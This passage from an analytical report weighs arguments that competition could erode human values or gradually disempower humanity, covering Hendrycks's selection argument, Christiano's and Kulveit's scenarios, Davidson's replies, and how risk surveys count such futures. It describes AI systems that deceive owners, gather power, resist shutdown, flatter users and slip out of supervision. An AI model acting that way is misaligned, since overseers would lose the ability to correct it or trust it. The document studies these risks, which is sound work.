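Taken literally, his definition excludes futures in which competition happens to lead where people would have chosen to go. Competition among rivals who can't restrain one another might, for example, produce cheap energy, long lives and wonderful music. That future wouldn't be evolutionary, and the premise would be false. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says he is really interested in whether anyone could have chosen, not whether they would have liked the result. On that reading, the premise is much more likely to be true. But the 15 per cent then includes futures that people would have been delighted with, so the share of drastically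 bad ones should be lower than before.

Accident could also decide the future. If nobody coordinates but selection is weak, the world might end up with whichever religion or constitution happened to spread early. Neither choice nor competition would have determined that outcome. Assadi's own observation that fast technological change interrupts selection supports this possibility. He would probably answer that selection resumes when technology slows down, which is reasonable but not certain.

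The word "strong" causes a different problem. If strong coordination means enough to stop the competition that matters, the premise is nearly true by definition, but forecasters can't estimate how likely such coordination is without knowing how much is needed. If it means something recognizable, such as treaties as effective as the one on ozone, they can at least try to estimate its probability. But a world slightly below that standard might still restrain the worst competition and avoid a future decided by competition.

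Even with these doubts, a weaker bound holds. If an evolutionary future has a 60 per cent chance when all three conditions are absent, the 0.15 falls to 0.09 and the final 0.06 falls to 0.036.

### From unchosen to catastrophic

Assadi argues that an evolutionary future could be an existential catastrophe, without claiming that it would be. The best possible futures may be many times better than merely good ones. How well something spreads is also a different property from how good it is. The two may be correlated, since today's world contains many good things and is largely a product of evolution, but he thinks it would be strange to assume a perfect correlation without a further moral argument. Competition would therefore probably not lead to the best futures, and this could mean losing most of the possible value. In the interview he gives the example of a future only 1 per cent as good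 as the best one.

An imperfect correlation means that competition will probably miss the best outcome, but the shortfall could be small or large. If competition reliably produced a future 70 per cent as good as the best, the correlation would still be imperfect, but few people would call that future a catastrophe.

His main evidence that the best futures are so much better is that the future could contain an enormous number of people or far fewer. But competition tends to produce large populations, so an evolutionary future might do very well on that measure. Any drastic shortfall would probably have to come from the quality of people's lives, and he says only that the range of possible quality is presumably large too.

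The argument may also count too many futures as catastrophes. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi accepts that a democracy might vote for a bad future or, as the interviewer suggests, a merely mediocre one. He adds that most possible futures aren't very good compared with the best one. If a future 1 per cent as good as the best is a catastrophe when competition produces it, it is also a catastrophe when voters choose it. To blame competition in particular, Assadi would have to show that people would have chosen something much better, and he doesn't try to.

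Whether this erosion of values would be permanent is a separate question, and Assadi gives two reasons it might be. The first is that people may come to like what competition has made. The second is that the largest social and moral changes in history have tended to follow changes in how people produce things, such as the moves to farming and then to industry. If only a few such changes remain, humanity might be stuck with the values of the last one.

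His own guess is that an evolutionary future would be "probably better than nothing". The balance of happiness and suffering in life on Earth so far might inform this guess, because evolution shaped nearly all of that life and nobody chose it. The guess also depends on which theory of well-being is right. If a good life consists in getting what you want, there is some reason for optimism, since evolution produces creatures whose wants are often satisfied in the environment they are adapted to. But there is no obvious reason to expect competition to supply particular things, such as listening to Beethoven, if a good life requires them.

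In *Against Maxipok* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Assadi reject the assumption that long-run futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. One of their reasons is that if defence is easier than attack, the resources of space might be divided among different value systems. The total value would then depend on the size of each share. This makes the last step of the calculation above look crude, because counting half of evolutionary futures as drastically bad puts a future worth 45 per cent of the best in the same category as either one worth nothing or one worth 90 per cent.

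### Hendrycks on the selection of AI systems

The process Assadi describes could take millions of years. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection might determine the character of AI systems much sooner.

He first claims that AI systems will meet the conditions for selection. Companies will adapt them to different tasks and give them different limits, so the systems will vary. Companies with less capable designs will copy more capable ones, so successful features will carry over into new systems. Some designs will therefore spread while others disappear.

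Competition also leads companies to remove human supervision of AI systems. At first, people check a system's work carefully. After months or years without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money and the company drops them. It then gives the system broader goals, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do this loses business to competitors that do it.

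The systems that do best in this environment are, in his word, selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own design at the expense of others, whatever they intend. A male lion that kills cubs fathered by its rivals doesn't understand genetics, but its genes spread because the mothers are soon ready to mate again. An AI system told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. If the second system occasionally profits from the extra options, it will tend to outcompete the first. By the same reasoning, competition favours systems that deceive people, acquire power and make themselves hard to switch off.

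Eventually AI systems design their successors, and humans lose influence over the next generation as well. A human lifetime could contain millions or billions of AI generations, giving selection time to override what the original designers wanted. Hendrycks thinks it wouldn't be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He considers several remedies, including designing the systems' motives carefully and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

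Much of the argument depends on the word "selfish", which he uses broadly. He says an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems, because humans lose some control. Tractors are selfish in roughly this sense, since they put farm workers out of a job and farmers buy more of them. Competition plausibly favours systems like that. The conclusion is alarming because it suggests that competition also favours systems that lie to their owners and resist being switched off, and that claim needs more evidence.

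### Wild animals or farm animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development resembles domestication more than selection in the wild. Farmers decide which cattle reproduce, as nobody does for lions, and they don't keep breeding from a bull that attacks them. If developers and customers decide which AI systems to copy, they can select for obedience and harmlessness. Cattle breeding meets all three conditions for selection, so selection can operate without producing anything selfish.

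This is a strong reply to the claim that selection by itself makes AI systems dangerous, but how reassuring it is depends on what the breeders can see and what they want. Unlike a farmer whose bull charges, a company may not notice when an AI system deceives it. If deceptive systems look more obedient than honest ones, selecting for apparent obedience will favour deception.

Suppose a design that will break the law grows 5 per cent faster per generation than law-abiding designs, but inspectors catch and withdraw 6 per cent of its copies each generation. Its numbers relative to the others are multiplied by 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 each generation, so it slowly disappears. If budget cuts reduce the share caught to 3 per cent, the factor becomes 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, and a design that starts with 1 per cent of the market has half of it after 251 generations, or about five years with a new generation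 every week. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken supervision in this way, while the domestication argument depends on supervision remaining good enough. The disagreement is largely about what share of such copies would be caught, which people could try to measure.

Breeders may also want something that is bad for everyone else. People breed guard dogs to be loyal to their owners and frightening to strangers. A company might prefer an AI system that never lies to the company but lies to its customers, regulators and rivals. Breeders also compete with one another. If a firm that breeds for honesty loses business to one that breeds for profit, no firm chooses which kind of system becomes widespread, even though each chooses its own. That would be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, even if every AI system in it were fully domesticated.

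Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. They disagree with Hendrycks mainly about whether competition leads to this last stage of his story.

If it does, the outcome is hard to place in Assadi's calculation. He treats a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI as happening before an evolutionary future can begin, so he subtracts its probability. But in Hendrycks's story, people gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors are doing the same, and competition also shapes those systems. A forecaster who put the whole story in the 20 per cent for extinction and AI takeover would exclude from the estimate a future decided by competition, which almost no one had chosen.

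## 2019 to 2026: Gradual loss of human influence to AI

In Hendrycks's story, competition favours AI systems that deceive people and gather power. People could also lose their influence without any AI system trying to take it. Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes one way this could happen, which he calls "going out with a whimper".

Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can soon find out whether a message persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much harder to check whether the message helped Bob work out whom he should vote for. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so he expects it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal. In his scenario, police forces will reduce the number of reported crimes, eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors will try to use their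 profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. For a while people will notice such failures and improve the measures. Later, improving the measures will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will leave that to trial and error too.

There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a time, and countries that slow down fall behind. Christiano writes that by the time civilization spreads to the stars, our current values are "just one of many forces in the world", and not a particularly strong one.

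Bostrom's whimper was more extreme, because a weak force in Christiano's future might still control a few per cent of a galaxy. Christiano thinks the danger is one of the most important problems we would face if we couldn't build AI systems that try to do what their users want.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if AI improved only gradually and never visibly turned against its makers. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit treats the second reason as the main one. He expects these systems to serve humans less well once human thinking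 is no longer useful to them.

In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the managers and investors who decide what to produce. People who earn no wages have less to spend, unless they own assets or the state supports them, so firms have less reason to make what these people want.

Ideas have always depended on people to spread, so a sect that persuaded all its members to starve would die out with them. If AI systems produced most of the world's books, jokes and arguments, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. AI systems could also learn to exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

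The argument about the state resembles Dafoe's suggestion that governments have treated citizens well partly because they needed them. If AI supplied revenue and labour, the state could run efficiently without its citizens' cooperation. Politicians might still sign laws, but AI systems would draft them and advise on what they meant. Automated security forces could also make a revolution much harder.

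Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Firms with few human employees can lobby against taxes on AI, and voters who have come to believe that machines should make decisions won't object. A law that gives everyone an income from AI profits helps only as long as people have enough political influence to stop its repeal. In a mild version, humans get richer while their share of power shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in the most extreme version to "cattle in an industrial farm".

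### Influence and value as separate tests

Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual change could lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment and "an irrecoverable loss of potential", and that this would be an existential catastrophe. They don't apply that term to every loss of influence.

It is less clear whether the loss of potential is an extra condition or simply follows from permanent disempowerment. The paper's title suggests the latter, since it names only disempowerment as the source of existential risk. One argument for this reading is that people who can't influence the future can't choose among the good futures otherwise open to them. But their AI successors might still choose one.

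Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment by influence alone. It occurs when humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it. They say this could happen even if people survived and prospered. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet the definition, because people might still be able to replace the system or take the decisions back.

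Bostrom's "flawed realization" is instead defined by how much of the achievable value a civilization realizes. The two tests can disagree in both directions:

| | Most of the achievable value is realized | Almost none of it is realized |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep their influence | Neither test is met | Value erosion without disempowerment |
| Humans permanently lose their influence | Disempowerment without value erosion | Both tests are met |

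Suppose that by 2200 AI systems run everything outside people's homes. Humans live long, comfortable lives, but nothing they vote for or buy will ever change anything important. The AI systems are conscious. They have friends, write music and argue about philosophy, and they fill the galaxy with others who do the same. This future has 90 per cent of the value it could have had.

For Sienicki and Sienicki, this is permanent disempowerment. It isn't a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense, because his "humanity" includes the AI systems. Someone who thinks self-government by *Homo sapiens* is itself a large part of what makes a future good would disagree, but would first have to explain why the 90 per cent figure is wrong.

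On Greaves's definition, the answer depends on what people had reason to expect. Suppose that when humans handed over control, there was a 30 per cent chance of a future worth 90 and a 70 per cent chance of one worth 2, giving an expected value of 28.4. If keeping control would have had an expected value of 60, the handover lost 53 per cent of it, slightly more than her lower threshold. The handover would then have been an existential catastrophe even if the future worth 90 came about. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also accepts that a future humans don't control could be good by our values. But he thinks this would be very hard to achieve, especially if people lost control by accident.

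Suppose that humans stay in charge and every AI system obeys them. Competition between companies and countries rewards people who care only about growth, and their children inherit the attitude. By 2300 nobody wants friendship or music, and voters use their complete control of the galaxy to build more factories. Humans have lost no influence, and they could rebuild whatever they have given up. None of Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) clearly applies. Yet if the missing activities made up most of the achievable value, this is a flawed realization. Obedient AI makes the outcome worse because it carries out the voters' wishes efficiently.

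Whether people lost influence may also depend on how their values changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts someone as disempowered if an assistant leads them to make value judgments that aren't authentically their own. If assistants had talked the voters of 2300 out of music, those voters would have lost power over their own lives despite holding every public office. They would not have lost it if competition had simply favoured people who never liked music, even though the galaxy would be full of factories in both cases.

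Influence is a practical test because people can assess it without agreeing on what a good future contains. They still need a baseline, which has to be limited influence rather than complete control, since a majority of voters in a democracy today can't reliably get one company's data centre switched off.

### How recent classifications file these futures

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* divides these risks by how they unfold. Decisive risks lead to a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Accumulative risks build up from harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy. In her "perfect storm" scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights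 weaken society until it can't recover from the next shock.

An accumulative route need not involve value erosion. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in the collapse of society, which would count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's 2013 scheme if nobody ever rebuilt. The society that Kulveit and colleagues fear might work very well and reach technological maturity, but not benefit humans. Both changes are gradual, but they would need different remedies. Spare food stocks and backup power grids would help with a collapse but do almost nothing about an economy that runs smoothly and does not serve people.

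*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless combines them. Its category of "gradual loss of control" covers unintentional risks that involve many agents and, much as in Kasirzadeh's definition, small disruptions that build up to a critical event. But its worked example comes from the literature on gradual disempowerment, with people losing their jobs to AI until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. If displaced workers instead lived well on welfare but had no say in anything, that would fit the category's name but not the example's outcome.

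*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the loss of human influence and "value lock-in" as separate dangers. It describes the loss of economic power as a route to the loss of political and social power, and lock-in as the risk that values stop changing. AI systems trained in the 1960s, for example, might have preserved moral errors that many people at the time didn't recognize. Lock-in can follow erosion, as it would if competition removed an interest in music and AI then made the loss permanent, but it can also preserve values that competition never affected.

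*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a similar story among its scenarios in which everyone dies. In it, robots become legal persons in 2030, join unions and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon become the world's main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. Classifying this future only by whether humans eventually died would leave out the version in which the robots let them live.

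Readers can infer little from the heading "loss of control" about whether anything valuable survives. Surveys that ask experts about "disempowerment" have the same problem.

### Would aligned AI protect people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of the mechanism but doubts it would disempower everyone. He thinks the convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or end with a small group of people in power. He guesses that everyone being disempowered even though alignment succeeds is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

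His main economic point is that humans could lose their wages without humanity as a whole losing income. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, copying might push those wages down to subsistence, as among Hanson's uploads, so the systems could save very little. A government could also tax their earnings at more than 50 per cent. Many people would still lose out, because most own little capital.

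In the discussion below the post, Kulveit replies that ownership depends on the state far more than people in stable countries tend to notice. A co-author adds that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone who lives entirely on a pension may starve if it stops. Owners may also have little say over money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend it.

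Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed after resisting their parliaments, and later British kings gave up power knowing about those executions. By analogy, AI systems would first have to take some countries by force, which would be an ordinary AI takeover. This is a good objection to the example, but not to the general claim that an owner can keep a title after losing control.

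Davidson also asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they are fairly healthy now. A simple model shows that they might. Let *H* be the share of all wealth that humans control, and suppose that organizations run by unaccountable AI systems absorb a fraction *k* of it each year. The state taxes those organizations' wealth and gives the money to humans. The tax rate would be 10 per cent if humans had full influence over politics and culture, but each kind of influence shrinks in proportion to *H*. The yearly change in *H* is then

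0.10 × *H*² × (1 − *H*) − *kH*

If *k* is 2 per cent, *H* falls from 100 per cent and settles at about 72 per cent. If *k* is 3 per cent, taxes can't keep up and *H* falls towards zero. Even at 2 per cent, a war or financial crisis that pushed *H* below about 28 per cent would start a decline that taxes couldn't stop. The numbers are invented, but they show that Davidson and Kulveit could agree on how the domains interact and still expect opposite outcomes.

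Davidson suggests that people can leave the problem until it appears, when they will understand it better and have AI to help. Under the model, waiting is reasonable if human influence is still well above the level at which its decline becomes self-sustaining, but risky if nobody knows what that level is.

### Whom the AI is aligned to

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". Kulveit uses it to mean AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He doesn't think this would prevent gradual disempowerment. Davidson replies that if AI were aligned even to this extent, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

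If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, Kulveit expects officials to end up approving decisions they no longer influence. If the systems serve the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of influence and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's declared aim of protecting the public.

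This gives Davidson his best argument. A few governments and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run them. If these people had honest superintelligent advisers, the advisers would warn them that they were about to lose everything, and they would have strong reasons to make a deal. A co-author of the paper answers that they might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI could do as it pleased with what they owned. Others would then have to make the same bargain to keep up. The leaders might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating.

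If Davidson is right, a few people could end up with all the power. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe would depend on what they did with it and whether anyone could ever replace them. Such a world would be closer to one of Ord's enforced dystopias than to the disempowerment of all humanity.

Davidson also disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Anyone who judges futures by their value should take this possibility seriously, but judging them only by human influence rules it out in advance.

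He then tries to construct the strongest version of the threat and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this version, about 20 companies in several rival blocs build advanced AI. People who use it get ahead, even though it keeps over 99 per cent of the resources for its own goals. Users come to believe that this is fine, that AI deserves its share, or that nothing beyond the next 20 years matters. They prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering the kind that would warn them. Humanity wastes nearly all the resources of space, though nobody has to die for this to happen.

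In this version, people's values and beliefs change as they lose influence, and this change is partly why they don't resist. Davidson still considers such a large cultural shift unlikely, partly because older generations would no longer die off and make room for new ideas. A co-author replies that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

### Resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out how people would react. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but neither includes any that would slow it down. People form unions, strike, vote for new parties and sometimes break machines, as English textile workers did in 1811 and 1812. Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has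 tighter control over companies, so Jedlička thinks a uniform and permanent worldwide outcome is unlikely.

This is a good reason to distrust any single smooth trajectory, but a weaker reason to expect that humans will keep their influence. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Strikes work mainly because employers need the strikers. Differences between countries help only if the more cautious ones can survive competition with the rest, which is the same problem that led Bostrom to propose a singleton.

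### Evidence about the mechanism

No country has yet run without human labour, so the evidence is indirect, such as comparisons with states funded mainly by oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that these states lose their incentive to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' work. It recommends taxing AI use before governments that depend on AI revenue lose interest in doing so.

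The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. Saudi citizens have little political influence, but most are not poor, so the example supports the claim about influence better than the claim about welfare. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, suggests that existing institutions matter too. Oil states also still need human officials and soldiers, whereas a fully automated state would not.

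Spam filtering is a smaller example. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the contest between users' AI agents and online platforms, observes that filtering removed most spam from people's inboxes but left them unable to affect how it worked or might change. Few people would call this a bad trade. The example shows that a service can improve while its users lose influence over it, though the platforms still needed those users as customers.

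*Who's in Charge?* looks for disempowerment in people's actual conversations with AI. It doesn't treat deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself, since the assistant may be right. It also distinguishes what happens to individual users from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It suggests the two may be linked because people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems, so anyone who wants to keep making their own decisions might be at a disadvantage even at that earlier stage. But a study of conversations can't show whether a government would stop listening to people it no longer needed.

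The premise that institutions serve people reasonably well today also needs evidence. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that the argument relies on institutions working well enough for people to notice and correct problems. If public debate is already too poor for that, society may have less protection than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and it would be harder to tell how much of any later decline AI had caused.

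## 2002 to 2026: What published probability estimates count

Researchers have published dozens of probability estimates for human extinction and existential catastrophe. Hardly any of these estimates directly address a future that is populous and rich but contains little of what people now value, so we have to infer from the wording of each question whether the estimate includes such a future.

One case will serve for every question. Suppose competition has produced trillions of uploads that work, copy themselves and care about almost nothing else. A million biological humans live comfortably on their investments but have no influence over the uploads. Nobody seized power or killed anyone to bring this about. The arrangement is permanent, and it achieves 5 per cent of the value the future could have had.

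### Bostrom's 25 per cent

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, setting the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit. The figure covers all four of his classes of disaster, so it includes the test case, but whimpers might account for nearly all of the 25 per cent or almost none of it.

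His verbal descriptions help only slightly. He thought that crunches were much less likely than bangs, that shrieks had "substantial probability", and that two whimpers (erosion through evolution and destruction by aliens) had "significant probability". He didn't say how whimpers compared with the other classes.

Bostrom also considered indirect evidence, some of which bears differently on value erosion than on extinction. If civilizations usually destroy themselves soon after developing advanced technology, that would explain why we see no sign of aliens. Evolutionary whimpers explain it less well, because colonists who care only about spreading should be at least as visible as colonists who also care about other things.

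Bostrom's simulation argument gives some reason to expect value drift. If people in many posthuman civilizations ran large numbers of simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours would be simulated. Bostrom concludes that the argument lowers the probability of a posthuman world with many free, rich individuals who have human-like motives. But it is weak evidence for erosion in particular, since our descendants might refuse for good moral reasons to simulate their ancestors.

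He also suspects that people overrate dramatic scenarios because they have seen so many in films. If so, they probably underrate a slow loss of values compared with a war against robots, though nobody can say by how much.

### Where dystopias fit in Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 6 and divided it by cause. He gave unaligned AI the highest probability, 1 in 10. He gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused risks 1 in 30 each, and "other anthropogenic risks" 1 in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each got 1 in 1,000.

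The researcher Michael Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that dystopian scenarios belong to the 1 in 50 row. The row also covers nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments, so it gives dystopias at most a 2 per cent chance. If the five dangers were equally likely, dystopias would get 0.4 per cent, four times the figure for nuclear war. Undesired dystopias are only one of Ord's three kinds, so their share would be smaller still. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and Aird thinks even that sounds too precise.

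Some value erosion might belong in the AI row instead. Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" that people increasingly optimize for inhuman values. Aird can't tell whether Ord included the slow slide in the 1 in 10, considered it negligible, or never estimated it.

An interview with 80,000 Hours, quoted in Aird's (2020) database of published estimates, suggests that Ord's 10 per cent figure may include a gradual loss of control. Ord broke the figure down into a 50 per cent chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20 per cent chance that we then fail to stay in charge of our future. He described the result as the chance that we "lost control of the future in a negative way". A gradual loss of control fits that description as well as a sudden one does. The test case fits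 it less well, because uploads are copies of human minds and no AI system took control from anyone.

The test case should count towards the total of 1 in 6 whichever row it belongs to, provided it becomes irreversible by 2120, because Ord counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes. Readers can easily miss this. *Extinction of the human species*, for example, describes *The Precipice* as an analysis of risks of human extinction. Anyone who quotes the 1 in 6 as a probability of extinction is wrongly counting permanent dystopias as extinctions.

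The most relevant of Ord's numbers may be one that isn't in the table. He put the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it at about 1 in 2. This estimate has no time limit. Combined with the 1 in 6, it leaves

1 − 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3

for catastrophes after 2120 and for futures that avoid catastrophe but still fall well short of the best. Value erosion that became irreversible in 2300 would be part of this third and not of the better-known 1 in 6. Of course, so would an engineered plague in 2300.

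Ord's estimates also assume that people will respond to the dangers. He says his figures would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending would stay at current levels. Responding to value erosion would require competitors to coordinate, which may be the hardest part to predict. Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the century's total risk, or 1.7 percentage points. A similar figure for economic competition would be useful, but Aird lists none.

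In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed how the risks had changed since he wrote the book. For instance, the danger of nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and governments had begun to take AI more seriously. He chose four risks for the lecture (climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI), which did not include dystopias.

### Questions about extinction

Before Ord's book, the most cited estimates in the field came from an informal survey that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the overall risk of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. In his post *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird notes that the survey apparently had only 13 participants. He also quotes a criticism that it did not account for response bias and that nobody had tested how well calibrated the respondents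 were.

Respondents also gave separate estimates for particular causes:

| Cause of extinction before 2100 | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 5% |
| Wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
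| Nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

Competition could contribute to several of these, most obviously the wars. But Sandberg and Bostrom measured severity by deaths, asking about a million dead, a billion dead and extinction. In the test case, competition kills nobody and the population is enormous, so the outcome isn't a disaster by this measure.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether there would be zero living humans on Earth on 1 January 2100. In July 2019 the median answer was 1 per cent and the mean was 8 per cent. The test case doesn't count as a yes, because a million humans are still living on Earth. A wonderful civilization of uploads might count as one if the last biological humans had happily uploaded themselves or moved to Mars. For futures like these, the answer to the Metaculus question can be the opposite of the answer to whether value was lost.

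A later tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute used a less strict threshold, counting a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

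The test case has a million biological humans, 200 times the threshold of 5,000, so it doesn't count even if uploads aren't human. If nearly all of the million had uploaded themselves, the answer would depend on whether uploads count towards the 5,000, but not on what the uploads cared about.

Estimates that count the collapse of civilization as well as extinction still leave out the test case, which involves neither. In *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong (2015) estimated the chance that various dangers would end all human life or cause a collapse from which civilization never recovered. They also discussed bad global governance in the future, which is closer to this report's subject, but believed they couldn't quantify the chance that it would have such an extreme result.

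### Questions about AI

Questions about AI more often concern how good or bad the future will be. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, AI experts gave a mean probability of 18 per cent that the long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", assuming that machines eventually reached human level. In a 2017 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent to an outcome described as "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". Under either wording, respondents could count the test case only if they judged it extremely bad.

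The next survey in the series, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022, added a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The group repeated it in a much larger survey in late 2023, in which 2,778 researchers took part and different subsets answered different versions. Grace and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

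| What the respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances would cause such an outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that they would do so within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it | 10% | 19.4% |

The answer to the third question should be no higher than the answer to the first, since failing to control AI is only one way that AI advances could cause the outcome. Yet the median answer to the third question is twice as high. Different people answered, but wording probably also influenced the results, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

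It is unclear whether the test case would count. The million humans have permanently lost their influence, but respondents could reasonably disagree about whether a comfortable retirement is "similarly severe" to extinction, and about whether uploads are an advance in AI. Value erosion in which humans keep their influence would clearly not count.

Carlsmith separated influence from value in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied the probabilities of six steps by 2070. The first five end with misaligned AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity, and the last is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. His numbers were

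0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

and he later raised the total to more than 10 per cent. The final 95 per cent leaves a small chance that AI systems take over and the future is still good. But the estimate has no room for a future that goes bad without a takeover by misaligned AI, so the test case doesn't count.

Bensinger (2021), in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, asked directly about the value of the future. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", with no time limit. The median estimate was 20 per cent for a loss caused by too little technical research on AI safety, and 30 per cent for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

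The test case easily meets the first part of both questions, because 95 per cent of the achievable value is missing, but its cause may disqualify it. If every system did exactly what its owner wanted and the owners' rivalry produced the result, the case does not count under the second question. It might count under the first if better research could have helped the owners cooperate, though that would stretch the word "technical". The high medians may also partly reflect who replied. A comment below the post mentions possible selection effects and quotes Bensinger's own suggestion that knowing his pessimistic views might have influenced some respondents.

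Another survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), included a scenario close to value erosion. The 75 respondents, all researchers in AI safety and governance, assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among a few scenarios, including war, deliberate misuse and takeover by a superintelligence. The scenario close to value erosion was the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which people gradually lose influence as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. The respondents disagreed widely, and no scenario was a clear favourite.

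To get the probability that the scenario will happen, we multiply such an answer by the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who put that probability at 10 per cent, and gave Christiano's scenario a fifth of it, would give the scenario a 2 per cent chance. But the test case still might not count as an example of Christiano's scenario, which depends on people choosing poor measures of what they want. A competitor can lose everything it values while measuring its profits perfectly.

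### Christiano's remainder

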